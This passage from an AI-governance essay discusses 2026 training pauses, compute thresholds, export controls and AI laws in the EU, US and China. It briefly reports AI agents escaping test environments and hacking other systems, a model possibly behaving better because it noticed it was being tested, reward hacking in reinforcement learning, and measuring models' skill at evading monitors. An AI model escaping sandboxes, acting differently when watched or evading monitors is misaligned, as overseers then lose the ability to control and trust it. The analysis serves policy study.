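Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. The essay outlines possible legislation and describes further steps Anthropic has taken alone. After finishing any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for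 AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay.

The 14-day wait only slightly slows the use of AI to build better AI. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every three months, each model would lose about 15% of the time it could spend helping to develop the next. The six-week delay is more substantial. Amodei points out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, Anthropic would lose about half its lead.

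The delay is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Anthropic's policy change, which is that holding back alone achieves nothing. Anthropic had stopped promising to pause alone but kept the right to do so. Nine months later it chose to hold back alone, and must have thought that this would achieve something. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The delay is consistent with his view if a few weeks of extra safety work are worth having and falling far behind is dangerous.

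Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic's example will at most lead other companies to adopt precautions that are still too weak. He also thinks that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so is against the company's interests.

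Anthropic also has an interest in how people see the delay. Amodei published the essay less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, and he presents Anthropic as an example for the industry. Outsiders cannot tell from the essay when pretraining would otherwise have started, or whether the company had other uses for the chips.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

OpenAI also wanted its rivals to slow down with it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories at a staff meeting in September, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI later proposed shared thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that its safeguards were adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org,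 the company argues that a laboratory can lose ground by holding back alone, and it describes its own pause as costly. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not set the exact threshold.

A joint slowdown would suit both companies commercially. Amodei writes that it would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. The proposal is not wrong for that reason, since companies will only keep an agreement they find tolerable, but rules written by the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers.

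On 29 September, during OpenAI's pause, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. A few days earlier, President Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. The accord therefore gave companies political support for letting outsiders watch their work, but little reason to expect the government to make their rivals slow down.

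### How rivals responded

| Step | Known response by other companies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Anthropic announced no pause, but reportedly cut non-essential training after its own incidents |
| Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, September | six companies signed an accord that backs similar steps |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, September | no known matching pause, and frontier releases continued |
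| Anthropic reveals a six-week delay, 30 November | too recent to judge |

Other companies were more willing to accept evaluators than to stop training. This would be expected in an assurance game, because a company can let evaluators in without falling behind. But it would also be expected if the companies wanted to look responsible and intended to keep racing.

Nobody is known to have sped up because OpenAI paused. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in October and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, but both had probably begun training well before the pause. OpenAI also didn't fall far behind, since it roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 less than seven weeks after resuming training. A leading company can evidently stop for a week or two without losing its place, so the fear that any pause gives a competitor the lead is exaggerated.

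### Why short pauses cannot settle the question

The futility argument compares what happened after a company held back with what would have happened if it had not. Nobody can observe the second course of events, and the pauses of 2026 were too short for their effects to stand out. If the leaders gain about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and a pause stops all progress while it lasts, the losses would be:

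| Restraint | Length | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days at most | 0.4 points |
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's delay | 42 days | 1.6 points |

Even if progress had doubled in speed since the summer, neither of OpenAI's pauses would have set it back by much more than a point, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five. The actual setbacks were probably smaller, because OpenAI paused only part of its work in August and its researchers could plan, analyse results and fix problems during both pauses.

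The companies also shared a reason to slow down. The Hugging Face incident alarmed all of them, and several had similar incidents of their own. If Anthropic cut back its training in the same months as OpenAI, it may have been reacting to OpenAI's example, to the hack or to its own models' behaviour. Telling these causes apart would require a rival that had heard about the pause but had no safety problem of its own.

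Companies are also likely to pause when they have the least to lose. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. It could have used the chips it took off training to serve customers, in which case it gave up less by pausing than it appeared to. A company with idle chips and a rival close behind might not have paused.

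These pauses tested only a small part of the argument. An eleven-day stop by one of two evenly matched companies was bound to have little effect on when the next agents arrived, and it does not show what would happen if a leader stopped for a year or all the leaders stopped together. Anthropic's six-week delay was longer, but if rivals first heard of it on 30 November, they could not have reacted earlier. Evaluators inside several companies could collect better evidence, because they would see whether a company moved chips, staff or release dates after a rival announced that it was holding back.

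## Which developers can limits on computing power still reach?

Once a training method is public, nobody can withdraw it, but developers still need chips to use it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Unlike a published method, a chip can be used in only one data centre at a time, and its maker can refuse to sell it. Inspectors can count chips, and a site with tens of thousands of them draws too much electricity to hide easily. Production also depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

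A compute threshold is the number of training operations, such as additions and multiplications, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, and laws in California and New York use 10²⁶. Developers can estimate how many operations a model will need before they start training it, when nobody yet knows what it will be able to do. On chips like DeepSeek's, running at 40% of their top speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,500 chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $140 million, so only large developers would have to think about a rule with that threshold.

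### How much computation R1 took

The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* makes it possible to estimate how many operations the reinforcement learning took:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × top speed × utilisation

DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours. Its H800 chips can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves, and 30% is a reasonable assumption here, because a model that writes long answers one token at a time often leaves its chips waiting for memory. The result is

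147,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 1.6 × 10²³

The chip-hours include some fine-tuning and leave out abandoned experiments, but these details hardly matter. Even if the chips had run at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, the total would have been about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the lower threshold.

A standard estimate of the computation used to pretrain the base model is six operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining would give the same total at 35% utilisation.

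The same calculation works for the agents trained by Together AI and Xiaomi, if Xiaomi's $2.6 million bought similar chips at $2 an hour:

| Training | Chip-hours | Operations | Times below 10²⁵ | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview, reinforcement learning | 9,200 | 1.0 × 10²² | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| R1, reinforcement learning | 147,000 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 64 | 640 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reinforcement learning | 1.3 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 72 |
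| R1, including its base model | 2.8 million | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 29 |

Neither threshold would have covered R1, even counting the computing power used to train its base model. A developer that downloads a base model and adds its own reinforcement learning falls much further below both thresholds.

Regulators could count the computation used to train a base model toward the total of anyone who trains it further. But once base models exceed the threshold, the limit would also cover a student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning a downloaded model. If regulators instead count only the computation each developer adds, they miss nearly all agentic training outside the largest companies.

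### Leading models below the threshold

Compute thresholds are also starting to miss leading developers. Kaplan (2026) revealed on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

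In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded the threshold. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods would bring this down to 10²⁶. If so, the threshold would still cover the very best models, though barely.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an earlier example of a leading model below the threshold. In a note that Willison quoted on his software blog in 2025, the researcher Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

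Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, but a small experiment suggests that better data may matter even more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The models used at most 10¹⁹ operations and were tested on fairly easy tasks, so the figures may not hold at the frontier. But they suggest that a recipe published without its data, as DeepSeek's was, can leave out the more valuable part.

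Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article. A tenfold cut would offset about three and a half years of progress at the rate Patel and Han measured, or about two years if efficiency triples each year.

### What thresholds leave out

Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, and a threshold on single training runs misses much of this use. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. OpenAI's total spending on this computation was $5 billion in 2024, compared with MiniMax's $141 million. By these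 figures, OpenAI spent 35 times as much in total but only 15 times as much on final runs, so comparing final runs alone understates its advantage by more than half.

A shortage of chips therefore restrains companies even when no threshold applies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers must divide their chips between pretraining, later training and serving customers. Over the year before the article appeared, they didn't have enough chips to expand pretraining while also doing the other two.

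In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how companies divide their computing power. Each company would log every job on its chips and cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen admit that a company could cheat under their basic version, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. The division of computing power is already one of three measures that Anthropic publishes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

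Rules for the leading companies would still leave most AI chips uncovered. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. New capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of the remaining chips are for rent, and a training run the size of R1's would be a small order for a large cloud company.

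### Kaplan's alternative to a single number

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits to pretraining loss and not go below each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss means a better model.

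The trouble is that pretraining loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, including agentic training. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

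A minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The relation between loss and capability also changes over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that measures of capability did not show a matching acceleration.

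Kaplan adds that a company could easily make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing the last part of pretraining. But a company that hid its model's ability by weakening the model would lose business, because customers pay for ability rather than a low loss.

His most important objection is that a limit on pretraining could increase agentic training. Laboratories would put smaller base models through more reinforcement learning, where a model can learn bad habits from a single badly designed reward. Anthropic audited four models that had gone through later training together, and misaligned behaviour fell as the base model grew, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested and might have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI,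 by contrast, worries that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI research AI does, with how much human supervision. Evaluators inside the companies would also test unreleased models. These measures reflect the danger more directly than a count of computing operations. But outsiders can estimate that count from chips and electricity, while Kaplan's measures require a company to let evaluators in. They therefore suit Anthropic and OpenAI, which have agreed to that access, much better than a developer that wants to avoid attention.

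### Training spread over many small sites

A developer that wanted to avoid attention could also divide a large training run among many small sites, but their chips could sit idle while the sites exchange results. Suppose the sites train a model with 10 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 20 gigabytes, which take 160 seconds to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, their chips are idle 94% of the time. If the sites exchange results only after every 500 steps, the chips are idle 3% of the time.

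Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that this could work, with a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines across three continents. By the six-operations rule, that took 6 × 10²² operations. By March 2026, volunteers had trained Covenant-72B over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

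That is three times the computation used for R1's reinforcement learning, but a seventh of that used to train its base model and about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining because separate machines can attempt tasks independently and send back only the results. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this way in 2025, although it improved only modestly on the model it started from.

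To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a secret project would need about 63 sites with 512 chips each, even if it lost no time to communication. It would have to buy or rent 32,500 chips without anyone connecting the orders, so chip sales would be easier to track than buildings. A developer repeating R1's reinforcement learning needs only one such site for twelve days and has no reason to split the training across several sites.

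### Why cheaper training also helps the largest developers

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of more efficient training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More developers can train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model with the computing power it already has (the performance effect). The largest developers therefore tend to reach new abilities first, even as older abilities spread to others.

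A simple version of the theory gives the length of the lag. If a leader has R times as much computing power as a follower, and efficiency improves g-fold a year, the follower has to wait T years until gᵀ = R, so

T = ln R / ln g

If the leader has ten times as much computing power as the follower and efficiency triples each year, the leader is 2.1 years ahead. By the time the follower reaches the leader's current level, the leader can get ten times as much out of its own chips.

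The formula explains why leaders stay ahead better than it predicts the size of their lead, because it assumes that both developers know the same methods and devote the same share of their chips to the final run. Real followers have lagged by much less than it predicts. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet most estimates put the best Chinese models only four to eight months behind. Under the formula, efficiency would have to improve at least 32-fold a year to produce such a short lag. Followers save computation by learning from the leaders' models and successes, and by running fewer experiments.

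It also concerns relative ability, which offers little reassurance if the danger depends on absolute ability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous even if the leading developers have a better one. They would have to use their models to defend against it.

### Chip export controls after R1

Export controls are meant to lengthen the lag by raising R. Under the formula, halving a follower's chips adds about seven and a half months to the lag if efficiency triples each year, and about three and a half months if it improves tenfold each year.

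Many people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Investors cut nearly $600 billion from the value of the chipmaker Nvidia. Within weeks of the release, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute suggested in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that American policy meant to slow China might have encouraged innovation instead. They also mention that five days before R1, the Chinese company iFlytek had released a reasoning model trained entirely on domestic equipment.

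DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The first export controls, in October 2022, restricted chips partly by how fast they could communicate with one another. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections than its best chip, the H100, but did AI arithmetic at the same speed. The United States extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, so R1 is little evidence of how well the stricter rules work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

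It was also unclear which chips DeepSeek had. Mercer and colleagues report an unproven claim by Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s. If true, this would show that the rules were easy to evade, and it would weaken the idea that DeepSeek had learned to do without advanced chips.

No plausible control could have kept 512 chips from a well-funded Chinese company. Controls have more effect on developers that need tens of thousands of chips to train large base models, run many experiments or serve millions of agents. Even these developers can rent chips in another country without importing any, which controls on sales alone don't prevent.

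The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. In late 2026 Chinese companies were still short of advanced chips. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and has praised a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure. He argues that they help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Nvidia would gain from more sales to China, and Anthropic gains if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips.

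Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, a month before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. The dispute was not settled by then. The strongest argument for the controls is that they gain months, but they also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

### Time to prepare for those no rule reaches

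Even if an ability will eventually spread to people whom rules on chips can't stop, the time before it does is useful. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer begins when a leading developer first shows that an ability is possible and ends when the ability is widely available. Toner argues that trying to prevent the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls as training got cheaper, and that governments should use the buffer to prepare.

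For hacking, the buffer is about half a year, based on how far the best open-weight model trailed in October 2026. The buffer usually ends when weights are released, because people who couldn't train a model with that ability can then download one. Also in October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 came out in June. This is mildly reassuring, but open-weight models had not yet had time to catch up with Fable 5.

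Half a year is long enough to use the best models to find and fix many software flaws, provided that users install the fixes quickly. It is much too short to improve ventilation in public buildings or to develop and stockpile vaccines against an engineered disease. Governments would therefore have to start on these biological defenses before any model shows the ability to help engineer a disease, or find a way to lengthen the buffer.

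Some of the buffer passes before outsiders know it has started. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from September scored 181.8 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic had still not released it in early December. Software makers and health agencies would gain at least two months if evaluators inside the company could warn them about such models.

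The buffer also complicates the case for unilateral restraint. A leader that trains a model, keeps it private and lets defenders use it gives them time to prepare. If the leader stops training and an open-weight developer carries on, the first model with a dangerous ability may be one that anyone can download, which would leave defenders no buffer. A leader that holds back can avoid this only if the followers are also slowed or defenders use the delay to prepare for abilities that no model has yet shown.

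## What can law do once weights and methods are public?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could have forced a similar shutdown of DeepSeek-R1, because users had downloaded it 10.9 million times. Even if they had deleted 99.9% of those copies, nearly 11,000 would have remained.

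Nobody can withdraw published weights or methods, but governments can still regulate future releases, large training runs, companies with assets to seize, cloud services that rent out chips, and businesses that sell access to models. So far they have mostly used this power to demand information from developers, and seldom to stop them from doing anything.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws now in force. It applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. Under European Commission guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must document how the model works, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

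The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model, secure it against theft, report serious incidents and reduce any serious risks, including loss of control. The Commission can extend these duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

The AI Act partly exempts open models, unless they pose systemic risk. Their providers do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the licence must let people use, modify and share the model freely, and a provider that charges for commercial use loses the exemption.

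Under the EU AI Act, R1 counts as a general-purpose model but falls below the systemic-risk threshold, even counting the compute used to train its base model. Its MIT licence should qualify it for the Act's open-source exemption. DeepSeek would then still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data it has kept private. Because DeepSeek released R1 before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply.

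Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million.

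These powers may not cover what happens inside a laboratory. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI formally, possibly that month, because their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can do little about a dangerous training run until the company puts the model on the market.

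### When someone else trains the model further

Thousands of people modify open models, and the European Commission did not want to regulate them all. Its *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

The rule does not apply to a company that keeps training its own model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, all later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model. DeepSeek is therefore responsible for R1, however little computation it used to turn its base model into R1.

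A different company that downloaded the base model and repeated R1's training would have no duties as a provider, because the reinforcement learning took only about 5% as many operations as training the base model. The company could make the reinforcement learning almost seven times as long and still have no such duties.

If the company does not know and cannot estimate how much computation the original model took, a different limit applies. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. R1's reinforcement learning took 1.6 × 10²³ operations, nearly five times the lower limit. The same training run could therefore make a company a provider if the base model's maker had kept its computation secret, but leave the company free of duties if the maker had published the figure, as DeepSeek did.

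The table applies both limits to three of the training runs described earlier, as if an outsider had carried them out on someone else's base model:

| Reinforcement learning the size of | Share of DeepSeek's V3 base model | Share of a base model that took 10²⁶ operations | If the original computation is unknown and there is no systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview's | 0.3% | 0.01% | not a provider |
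| R1's | 5% | 0.2% | provider |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro's | 42%, so a provider | 1.4% | provider |

The limit is a share of the original computation, so it rises with the size of the base model. An outsider could add 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 200 times R1's reinforcement learning, to a base model that took 10²⁶ and still not become a provider. At the price Xiaomi paid, that much training would cost about $60 million. The rule is therefore most lenient for the largest base models, where agentic training is likely to produce the most capable agents.

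Freshfields explains that the limit is a proxy for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It is a poor proxy for the effects of reinforcement learning, which made R1-Zero about five times as accurate on a mathematics contest with less than 5% of the computation used for the base model. Testing what the modified model can do would catch such a change, but testing costs money, and small developers modify models all the time. The Commission could require testing only for modifications above a modest cost, or only for those meant to produce agents. It has some freedom to change course because the guidelines are non-binding, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

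### California, New York and China

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Only the developer's own computation counts, so a start-up that improves a downloaded model does not have to include the operations the original maker used. Most of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

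New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred a company from releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

China has no single AI law, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the Chinese public. Companies must register a service with the internet regulator if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2025, the regulator had registered 748 services nationally, and local offices had registered another 435 applications that used registered models, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations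 surge in 2025* (2026). Regulators can take down unregistered services, and app stores must check that a service is registered before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | documentation and, for systemic risk, testing and risk reduction | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and restrictions on sale |
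| SB 53 | those using more than 10²⁶ operations, mainly if revenue exceeds $500 million | a published safety plan, and incident reports within 15 days | up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | much the same companies | a published safety plan, and incident reports within 72 hours | up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Chinese generative AI rules | public services that could influence opinion | registration and security assessment | removal of the service |

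None of these laws restricts a training method, so a company may train agents by outcome-based reinforcement learning if it completes the required paperwork. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks comes closest to a restriction, since a provider might have to change its training to comply. China's registration rules do not apply to a laboratory that trains a model but never offers it to the public.

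The American laws also don't cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, because training them took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. For these models, Anthropic did not have to publish the safety report that California requires with each new frontier model.

### Limits on publishing weights

Even if a government cannot recall published weights, it may still be able to stop the next release. The United States has no law for stopping such releases. In January 2025 it issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public. It withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

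In the summer of 2026, administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and American companies campaigned against the restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) names two of these companies. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models. Anthropic competes with the models' makers and would probably gain customers from a ban, so its opposition carries more weight, although a company can oppose a blanket ban and still support a narrower one. In December the Business Software Alliance was still asking lawmakers to preserve access, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

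American open models are also reportedly excluded from the government's voluntary safety review of new frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because an open model needs its review before release, when the developer can still fix or withhold it, while a hosted model can be repaired or withdrawn later. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans on open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else.

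A licensing law could also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

China has more power over the supply of open models because most of the capable ones are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 less than three weeks after the talks became public.

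On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft covers large-model technology that meets criteria such as 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on certain rankings. The controls exclude technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers, so they would not cover Kimi K3. They would probably cover a successor of the same size, 2.8 trillion parameters.

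The draft does not ban open releases. It would simplify licences for exporting open-source technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and would still let companies sell access to their models over the internet. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes narrower outright prohibitions, which cover models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries have yet to issue final rules.

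Some Chinese scholars want to go further. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would register basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and generally keep the most sensitive models closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar the release of any model whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws. That rule might have blocked the release of GLM-5.3, which turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks.

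Beijing has reasons to hesitate. Open models win foreign users and help Chinese chipmakers design hardware for those models. An engineer at Z.ai also told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States has that power but already has better models. This argument is stronger for China's own security than for everyone else's, because a criminal may need only one copy of an agent.

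Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a crackdown ever since R1, but the open releases have continued. Some companies have held models back for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max while giving away most of the Qwen family. Because universities and start-ups depend on other companies' base models, a Chinese limit on releases could slow small developers around the world more than any American or European law now in force.

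### A ban and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill on 3 September 2026 that goes further than disclosure. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026).

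The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. The other is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The words about modification matter for a method like R1's. If a cheap round of reinforcement learning would turn a base model into a banned system, the base model would be illegal too, so a company could not escape the law by leaving the last step to its users. But the clause would be hard to apply fairly, because a developer would have to predict what anyone could do to its model with methods that might not exist yet.

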